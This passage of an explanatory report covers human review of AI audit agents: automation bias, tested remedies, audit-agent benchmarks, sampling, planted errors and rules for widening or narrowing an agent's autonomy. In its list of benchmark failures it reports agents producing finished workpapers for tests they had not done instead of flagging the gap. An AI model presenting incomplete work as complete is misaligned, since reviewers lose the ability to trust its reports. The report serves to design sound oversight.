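With the agents' help, the average success rate of the students' attempts rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and the students tried a wider range of approaches. But they changed little of the agents' finished work. The Detector flagged 275 of 310 attempts, and the student's recorded category matched the Detector's in 96% of those. Students submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. They rated 43% of attempts as high or critical in severity, compared with 14% when they worked alone.

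These figures are consistent with careful review, since the Detector may have chosen the right category most of the time, and a good draft needs no editing. The students also seem to have rejected many of the Detector's flags, because they judged only 51 of the 310 attempts successful, which means at least 224 of the flagged attempts did not count as successes. Many students apparently kept the Detector's label without agreeing that the conversation contained a failure. Nobody independently checked which conversations contained failures, so success may have risen partly because the Detector's flags led students to call more conversations failures.

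An accounting firm can learn very little from the percentages. The students had no licence at risk and only 12 minutes, and they were looking for failures in a system that, according to the Detector, failed nearly nine times in ten. Brackwell's reviewers look for rare errors. They can also compare the agent's answer with an invoice or a bank statement, whereas it is often a matter of opinion whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

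Suggested messages gave the students options to choose from and build on, though a few said the suggestions narrowed their thinking, while the Detector and report-writing agents gave them a finished judgment to approve. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the reports when working with AI. Park and colleagues argue that a person's involvement depends on which part of the reasoning the agent has already done. The same applies to an audit file that reaches the manager with a conclusion already written.

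### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Most proposals for improving review at the gate rest on research from outside auditing.

| Remedy | Source of the closest evidence | Tested on auditors? |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a view before seeing the agent's | Veterinary radiology | No |
| Showing source documents | Flight simulation | No |
| Requiring reasons | Audit experiments, flight simulation | Yes |
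| Limiting the daily load | Primary care, breast screening | No |
| Rotating reviewers | Research on radar operators | No |
| Adding a second reviewer | Flight simulation, breast screening | No |

The reviewer could be given the pump invoice, the order and the correspondence, and asked to record whether she thinks the invoice is a duplicate before seeing the agent's answer. The FRC's guidance suggests something similar for some tools, such as having an auditor list the risks of misstatement herself before comparing her list with the AI's, but the regulator offers no test of it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with an AI tool. Recording a provisional answer first didn't make the radiologists slower, but it made them less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong.

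Having a reviewer work independently of the agent isn't enough to make an audit more accurate. Suppose the agent is wrong on ten invoices out of 1,000, and a reviewer working alone is wrong on 50 others. They disagree on 60 invoices, and the agent is right on 50 of those. If the reviewer always keeps her first answer, the audit ends up with 50 errors instead of ten. Disagreement is useful as a signal to recheck the documents, preferably with a colleague.

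Reviewers need at least access to the source documents, because a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can't discover what it left out. But she may not use them. The students in the flight simulator had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed the automated aid's bad advice about two times in three. A firm could make the documents harder to ignore by asking the reviewer to enter a fact found only in them, such as the quantity on the delivery note. The simulator results suggest this might help, but the experiment didn't test it.

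Requiring reviewers to give reasons is the remedy with the best support from studies of auditors. *Enhancing auditors' professional skepticism through nudges* tested two mild prompts, one based on social norms and one on having to justify a decision, and found that they increased scepticism. Peters found that encouraging auditors to think of counterarguments reduced the harm that automation did to their scepticism. In their flight simulator study, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

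None of these experiments covered months of daily approvals. A reviewer who must justify 20 clearances a day may soon paste the same sentence into all of them, and an agent could easily draft it for her. It would be better to require a written reason only for the more important items, and to ask for something specific to each one, such as the strongest evidence against the agent's conclusion.

**Limiting the daily load.** The study of primary care reminders supports fewer interruptions but not a specific limit for auditors, so 20 reviews a day for Brackwell is a guess until the team measures its own results. Tiredness may also matter less than people expect. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings of Screening Mammograms on Rates of Breast Cancer Detection* (2016) reports an English trial with more than a million women, in which two readers examined each batch of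 mammograms. In half the batches, the second reader worked in reverse order so that the two would not be tired at the same point. This made no significant difference to the number of cancers they found. The batches were short, typically about 35 cases, so the trial is weak evidence about auditors working eleven-hour days in busy season.

The idea of rotating reviewers goes back to Norman Mackworth's wartime research for the British air force, published in 1948 as *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*. Volunteers spent two hours watching a clock hand that occasionally made a double jump, and they began to miss more of the jumps after the first half hour. Changing tasks every half hour is reasonable for someone watching a screen, but it suits an audit less well, because a reviewer who has spent a month on Brackwell's steel suppliers knows what their invoices normally look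 like. Rotating reviewers monthly or quarterly would keep more of that knowledge, and a newcomer may question an explanation that her predecessor had stopped noticing. That last advantage is plausible, but Mackworth's experiment doesn't test it.

A second reviewer often knows that the first has approved the item, so their checks may not be independent. If they were, two reviewers who each catch 80% of errors would together catch 96%. *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000) found that two-person crews in a simulator were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation didn't report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events.

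Under the cost rule, a second review is worth more when it is independent of the first. At Brackwell, with a 1% chance that the agent is wrong, an independent second review that costs $60 and raises detection from 80% to 96% pays for itself on invoices above $75,000. If the second reviewer relies on the first reviewer's judgment and detection rises only to 85%, the break-even invoice is $240,000. The second reviewer should therefore work without seeing the first reviewer's decision or the agent's.

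An audit team could reserve second reviews for the items with the most at stake, much as a Swedish trial did in breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the MASAI trial of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) used an AI system's risk scores to send most mammograms to one radiologist and only the riskiest to two. The radiologists also saw the system's marks on the images. In early results, they found at least as many cancers as under the usual arrangement, with 44% less reading. However, the researchers could check their results against later biopsies, while an audit team seldom learns the true answer unless it plants errors or rechecks a sample.

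## Testing the gate and deciding how much the agent may clear alone

Brackwell's audit team has to decide which of the agent's conclusions can stand without a reviewer. Published tests of AI agents on audit work give a rough idea of how often agents are wrong, and on which tasks. The team still has to test its own gate, because the error rate also depends on Brackwell's records, the agent's settings and the people who review its work.

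### Eleven models and 45 workpapers

*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, September 2026) tested eleven AI models on the work of junior auditors at six invented companies in manufacturing and staffing services. The companies had an average of 179 files each, such as ledgers, invoices, bank confirmations and an audit plan. The agents had to complete 45 workpapers, which here are spreadsheets where auditors record their tests, evidence and conclusions. Each model attempted each workpaper eight times.

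Licensed accountants prepared or reviewed the reference answers. Each workpaper had about ten scored checks, for example whether a certain transaction appeared with the right amount or whether the conclusion was correct. A workpaper passed only if it met every check that applied.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 69.17% of its attempts. It met 95.84% of the individual checks, so many of the failed workpapers were mostly right. If ten checks each had an independent 95.84% chance of passing, all ten would pass only about 65% of the time. All-or-nothing grading is still reasonable for deciding whether to skip review, because somebody has to find the one wrong figure. A pass doesn't prove that a workpaper has no errors, since the checks cover only selected parts of it.

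Auditors who compared the agents' workpapers with the reference versions found four recurring kinds of error:

- The agent added information without considering its effects, such as a figure that changed a column total it didn't belong in.
- The agent opened only the most obvious document. In one case it read a shipping schedule and concluded that some details were unavailable, although the full shipping log contained them.
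- The agent relied on the company's own records when better evidence existed, such as a company report of customers' payments instead of the bank statement.
- The agent completed a test it should have left open. When it lacked documents from after the year-end, it tested transactions from the current year instead.

The last of these is the most worrying for an approval gate. An uncertainty trigger works only if the agent reports that it couldn't finish, and here the agent produced a finished workpaper for a test it hadn't done.

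Participating auditors estimated that each workpaper would take a person two to twelve hours, while the median agent took seven to twelve minutes, depending on the type of workpaper. The estimates leave out senior review and corrections. The agents' writing would add to review time because they tended to explain at length how they had reached an answer without clearly stating what the evidence showed. Huang and colleagues published no accuracy figure for human auditors, so the test can't show whether agents make more mistakes than the juniors they might replace.

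Seven of the paper's eight authors worked at Modus Audit when they did the research, and the company supported it. Modus describes itself as an audit technology platform and holding company, and has raised $85m partly to invest in accounting firms. Two authors, Arush Jain and Pranav Pillai, are among its founders, according to Accounting Today. Modus sells AI tools to auditors, so it benefits from the finding that agents are fast but need professional oversight. However, the researchers released the tasks and the grading code, so competitors can check the results.

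### Failures that cluster by task

Opus's failures were concentrated in certain workpapers. It passed all eight attempts on 20 of the 45 workpapers (44.44%). If every attempt had the same independent 69.17% chance of passing, it would have done so on only about 5% of them (0.6917⁸). It also failed all eight attempts on about six workpapers, when even one such case would be very unlikely under the same assumption.

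Average pass rates across all eleven models also varied widely by type of work.

| Type of workpaper | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Completeness of journal entries | 94.51% |
| Accounts payable | 68.18% |
| Cash | 56.06% |
| Fixed assets | 54.17% |
| Debt | 52.08% |
| Testing of risky journal entries | 16.86% |
| Revenue | 7.58% |
| Accounts receivable | 4.17% |

An audit team that used one average for all of this work would review too much of the first row and too little of the last. Clustering is therefore a reason to set a separate gate for each task. The team might check only a sample of the agent's work on whether the journal entries are complete, but have a person review every workpaper on what customers owe.

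Some of the clustering could come from unfair grading checks, which would make a model fail the same workpaper every time. Accountants did revise the checks, though, after comparing them with several models' answers. The rates in the table are also a poor guide to any particular client because they come from only six invented companies.

Repeating a task is a weak safeguard when failures cluster on particular tasks. Eight runs that agree may all contain the same mistake, and in the experiment Opus got about six workpapers wrong on every repeat.

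Review by another agent helped more. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues gave ten models the same 45 completed workpapers and told them to correct any errors. Thirteen workpapers passed before review. After Opus reviewed them, 28 passed and 17 still failed. After GPT-6 Astra reviewed them, only 15 passed. Some workpapers scored lower after a model's review. A team that wants to use one agent to check another's work therefore has to test the reviewing agent as well.

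### An agent against a plain rule checker

Some audit work doesn't need a language model. American listed companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that labels each number so that software can read it. A fixed program can then check, for example, whether current and noncurrent assets add up to the reported total.

*AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) compared such a program with AI agents. In the system it tested, AuditFlow, one agent starts from the accounting rules and another from the company's figures. A third sends them back to investigate if they disagree. Fixed programs do the arithmetic and apply the rules. The test used 1,000 errors that a rule engine had already recorded in company filings. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both the reported value and the value that should have been reported.

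| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with access to the fixed programs | 68.60% |
| Fixed programs without a language model | 86.70% |
| AuditFlow, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.70% |

AuditFlow corrected 11 of the plain checker's errors and introduced one new error. Of the five other models tried in AuditFlow, one did slightly better than the checker, one tied with it and three did worse. On a smaller set of 300 cases, removing the fixed checks lowered Sonnet's score from 88.67% to 62.00%.

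The agents contributed more when the checker had gaps. With a narrower version of one rule, letting the agents report errors the checker had missed raised Sonnet's score from 69.67% to 84.33%, but lowered the score of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, from 68.33% to 59.67%. Brackwell's team should therefore use fixed rules wherever it can write them, and let an agent depart from them only after testing that model.

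All 1,000 cases contained an error, so the comparison does not measure false alarms, which would make up most of the reviewers' workload at Brackwell.

### KPMG's parallel audit

Tests that use invented companies and known errors are easier to score than a real audit, but KPMG's trial came closer to practice because it ran alongside the normal audit of a British listed company. KPMG's UK head of audit told the Financial Times, in an article The Irish Times carried, that the agents went much deeper than the regular team in several cases and sometimes asked better questions.

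These are impressions from a firm that hopes to sell AI-based audits. KPMG hasn't published how many misstatements the agents found or missed, how many false alarms they raised, or how many hours people spent correcting them. It declined to disclose the exact size of the team, so any saving in labour is hard to judge. It hadn't answered ITPro's request for more details when that article appeared.

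A parallel audit could supply useful error rates because two teams examine the same accounts. Suppose the human team finds 20 misstatements, the agents find 18, and 15 appear on both lists, making 23 different misstatements. The humans found 15 of the agents' 18, or 83%. If the teams worked independently, the humans' 20 would also be about 83% of the true total. The total would then be about 24, so both teams would have missed about one misstatement.

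The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same difficult errors. KPMG's staff briefed the agents and challenged their conclusions, so the two lists might not have been independent. Even so, publishing these counts for each audit KPMG plans to add to the trial would be more informative than further examples of good questions.

### Measuring the whole gate

Brackwell's team needs to know how accurate the agent is, which items the gate stops, and what reviewers do with those items. Suppose the agent handles 50,000 invoices in one quarter, of which 50 are wrong. It clears 48,750 alone and sends the other 1,250 to reviewers with a proposal to clear them.

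| Measure | Definition | Brackwell's quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Errors passed unreviewed | Wrong invoices that the agent cleared alone, by count and by value | 20 invoices, misstated by $30,000 |
| True alarms | Share of the items sent to reviewers that are wrong | 30 of 1,250, or 2.4% |
| Reviewer detection | Share of those wrong items that reviewers correct | 24 of 30, or 80% |
| Reversals | Proposals that reviewers overturn, rightly or wrongly | 24 rightly, 16 wrongly |
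| Delay | Time from the stop to the decision | Half within a day, 5% over four days |
| Cost | Reviews at $60 each | $75,000, or $3,125 per error corrected |

The team needs both the count and the value of errors. Reviewers missed six errors, fewer than the 20 that passed without review. But reviewers see most of the large invoices, so those six might add up to $210,000, seven times the total for the other 20. In that case the team would gain more by improving the reviews than by sending more invoices to reviewers.

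A single measure can also mislead. Few reversals, like a high approval rate, don't show whether reviewers are careful. If the firm rewards short delays, reviewers have a reason to decide quickly, so the team should look at delay and detection together.

The software's log can show the number of reversals, the delay and the cost, but not how many errors passed unreviewed or how many the reviewers missed, because nobody knows which invoices are wrong. To estimate those numbers, the team can recheck a random sample of cleared invoices and plant known errors.

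### Rechecking 300 cleared invoices

Suppose the team picks 300 invoices at random from those the agent cleared alone, and an auditor checks each against its source documents without seeing the agent's reasoning. If she finds no errors, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%, by the rule of three (three divided by the number of invoices checked).

That limit is loose, because 1% of 48,750 invoices is nearly 490, while the true number of errors in this example is 20. The sample also counts every invoice equally, so it can't limit the amount of money misstated. The team needs monetary-unit sampling for that. If the auditor would recognise only 80% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.25%.

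If she finds one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%. She should also find out why the agent missed it, since the same cause may affect other invoices.

A random sample of all cleared invoices can contain no errors even when the agent is often wrong on one type of work. Suppose 2% of the cleared invoices are for building work, and the agent is wrong on a fifth of those and never on anything else. The overall error rate is only 0.4%, and a random sample of 300 would contain about six building invoices. About 30% of the time, the sample would include no errors, although the agent had wrongly cleared 195 invoices. To detect this, the team has to sample each type of work separately. But dividing the same 300 checks among eight types gives fewer than 40 for each, so even a sample with no errors would only put an upper limit of about 8% on the error rate for that type.

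The number of checks should depend on what the team wants to let the agent do. Under the cost rule and the values used earlier for Brackwell, each gate threshold corresponds to an error rate.

| Gate threshold | Error rate that justifies it | Clean checks needed for 95% confidence | Cost at $60 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 1% | about 300 | $18,000 |
| $50,000 | 0.3% | about 1,000 | $60,000 |
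| $150,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | $180,000 |

These numbers are cautious because the table uses an upper limit on the error rate, while the cost rule calls for the best estimate. Caution is sensible before the team removes a review, but it also means that some types of work will never qualify. If Brackwell receives only 200 invoices a year for building work, it is simpler to have a person review all of them.

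### Planting 100 errors

Random checks reveal little about reviewers because few of the items they see are wrong. The team can instead plant errors for which it knows the correct answers. Suppose it plants 100, of which 90 reach a reviewer and 63 are corrected.

The gate stopped 90 of the 100 planted errors and reviewers corrected 63 of those (70%), so the whole process caught 63%. Ten errors passed because the agent cleared them alone, and 27 because a reviewer approved them. The team should improve the reviews first, because raising the reviewers' catch rate to 90% would have brought the number of corrected errors to 81, while stopping all 100 errors at the gate would have brought it only to 70 if reviewers still caught 70%.

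With only 90 cases, the reviewers' true detection rate could plausibly be between about 60% and 78%. The whole range is below the 80% that the team used in the cost rule. Using 70% instead raises the threshold for items with a 1% error rate from $15,000 to about $17,100, so the team would review slightly fewer invoices. The threshold rises because a less effective review is worth less, but that doesn't justify leaving the reviews as they are.

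The auditor can add false invoices to the copy of the data that the audit software uses, but not to Brackwell's own ledger. Someone outside the review team must keep a list of the false invoices and remove them before anyone draws a conclusion about the accounts. The software must also stop the agent from asking Brackwell's staff about them.

Planted errors should vary in difficulty, because catching 100 easy duplicates doesn't show that reviewers would catch a forged delivery note. Good examples include errors from earlier audits and the kinds that agents made in Huang and colleagues' test, such as basing a conclusion on the company's own report when a bank statement contradicts it.

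The number of planted errors also affects the result. Adding 100 to one quarter's 1,250 reviews would raise the share of wrong items from 2.4% to nearly 10%, and people search more carefully when they find errors more often. Spreading the 100 over a year would distort the result less. The test covers only the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant, so the team still needs random checks to find the rest.

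### Testing beforehand or reviewing afterwards

An accounting firm can gain confidence in an agent's work by testing it thoroughly before release, by having people review its output, or by doing both. The FRC says less extensive review may be appropriate if a tool performs well in tests and staff know how to use it. It says people should review more if the tests reveal frequent errors, or if auditors write their own prompts and the firm can't test them all.

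Suppose one agent wrongly clears 10 of 1,000 exceptions and nobody reviews its decisions. Another wrongly clears 50 of 1,000, but reviewers correct 80% of its errors. Ten errors remain in both cases. The first arrangement fails if the firm's tests were unrepresentative, and the second fails if the reviewers get tired or careless.

In one of the regulator's two invented examples, the firm relies mainly on testing for its contract-scoring tool. In the other, the tool that summarises board minutes can have more faults when the firm approves it, because an auditor will read the minutes anyway. The regulator would accept an AI procedure with a higher risk of faulty output if the audit as a whole would still be less likely to miss a material misstatement than with the alternatives.

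Firms often have a formal certification process to establish that a tool works as intended. The FRC's guidance assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so certification for matching invoices wouldn't cover reading leases. Tests may cover ordinary and unusual cases, a diverse range of companies, and known weaknesses such as overconfidence. These tests are more important because firms usually can't inspect the data a vendor used to train its model.

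Before full certification, a firm may release the agent to a few teams, which often still do all the conventional work as well. KPMG's trial worked this way. Doing both is expensive, but it gives the firm evidence from real records before anyone relies on the agent.

### When a firm should test again

The FRC lists five reasons why a firm may choose to recertify a tool. They might arise in Brackwell's audit as follows:

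- An update materially changes the tool's performance, for example because the vendor has replaced the model.
- The firm wants to use the tool for something materially different, such as customer contracts instead of supplier invoices.
- Someone notices a problem, such as a series of wrongly cleared surcharges.
- Auditing standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's own policies change.
- A certain amount of time has passed since the last certification.

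The first reason is hard to apply because a firm often can't tell whether an update matters until it has tested it. Small changes can have large effects. Huang and colleagues raised GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort, which controls how much work the model does before it answers, from the lowest setting to the highest. Its pass rate rose from 23.61% to 71.11%, and the average cost of an attempt rose from $1.32 to $8.27. A firm that certified the tool at the highest setting and later lowered the setting to save money would be using a much worse tool under the same name.

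A firm should therefore record the whole configuration it tested, including the model version, settings, prompts and connected programs. *Continuous Assurance of Agentic Security Auditors for Software Delivery Decision Gates* (Lupo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that enforces this for AI tools that look for security flaws in software. The system accepts evidence about a tool only if it comes from the configuration now in use. When the researchers switched from one OpenAI model to another, the system rejected the evidence collected with the old one. Without enough valid evidence, its verdict is "inconclusive", and a policy set beforehand determines whether to block the software change or allow it as a recorded exception.

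The researchers tested how quickly the system updated its verdicts, not whether those verdicts led to better decisions, and nobody has shown that the system would improve an audit. Still, its design separates two events that an audit team could easily confuse. The old test results no longer apply if the model changes, but they remain valid if Brackwell's materiality falls, although the team may then need to hold the agent to a stricter limit.

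### Widening and narrowing the agent's autonomy

The team should decide in advance what evidence would justify letting the agent clear more alone, and what evidence would justify letting it clear less. Otherwise, a manager who is short of staff in February can easily find a reason to raise the gate threshold. For Brackwell's supplier invoices, the rule might have three levels, applied separately to each type of invoice.

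| The agent may clear alone | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None, because every new type of invoice starts here |
| Invoices below $15,000 | 300 random checks with no errors |
| Invoices below $50,000 | 1,000 random checks with no errors |

All the checks must come from the configuration in use and from the range of amounts that the agent would newly clear. A thousand correct clearances of $1,200 invoices are weak evidence that the agent would clear a $40,000 invoice correctly. At the lowest level, the reviews can serve as the checks if reviewers record their own answers before seeing the agent's.

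The rule must also prevent the team from repeating a test until the agent passes. An agent with a 1% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing one test of 300 checks, but a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 such tests. Extending a test also makes it easier to pass. If the team finds one error in 300 checks and adds 173 more without finding another, the total of one error in 473 would normally support the same 1% limit. But allowing this extension raises the chance that an agent with a 1% error rate passes from about 5% to 7.5%. The team should set the number and dates of the tests in advance and count all the results.

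Once the agent has more autonomy, the team can keep checking 300 clearances of each type every quarter and move the agent down a level if the number of errors exceeds a set limit. That limit determines how often the team restricts a good agent or fails to restrict a bad one.

| Move the agent down after | Chance per quarter if 0.1% of clearances are wrong | Chance per quarter if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
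| One error | 26% | 95% |
| Two errors | 4% | 80% |

For low-value invoices, moving the agent down after two errors is a reasonable compromise if an auditor investigates the cause of the first one immediately. Near $50,000, where the team expects an error rate of 0.3% or less and each mistake can cost more, one error should be enough to move it down. The agent should stop clearing related invoices as soon as there is any sign of fraud, even if the quarter's results are not in yet.

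If the reviewers were the ones who missed the planted errors, narrowing the agent's autonomy could make them miss even more, because it would send them more invoices. The team should first reduce the reviewers' load, give them better evidence or add an independent second review.

Someone who doesn't benefit from the saved hours should approve each increase in autonomy, and the audit file should record the test results and the date. Good results on invoices would not justify letting the agent decide about fraud, going concern or the audit opinion.

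When the model or its settings change, the agent goes back to the lowest level until it passes again. The team can rerun a stored set of old invoices overnight, including every one the agent once got wrong, to find obvious problems before it pays for new checks. But the agent may do better on those familiar cases than on new ones, so passing them shouldn't restore its autonomy. Returning each type of invoice to the $15,000 level costs $18,000, so frequent updates would be expensive. If a vendor releases a new model in December, Brackwell's auditor would probably do better to keep the old version until she has signed the opinion, provided the vendor still offers it.
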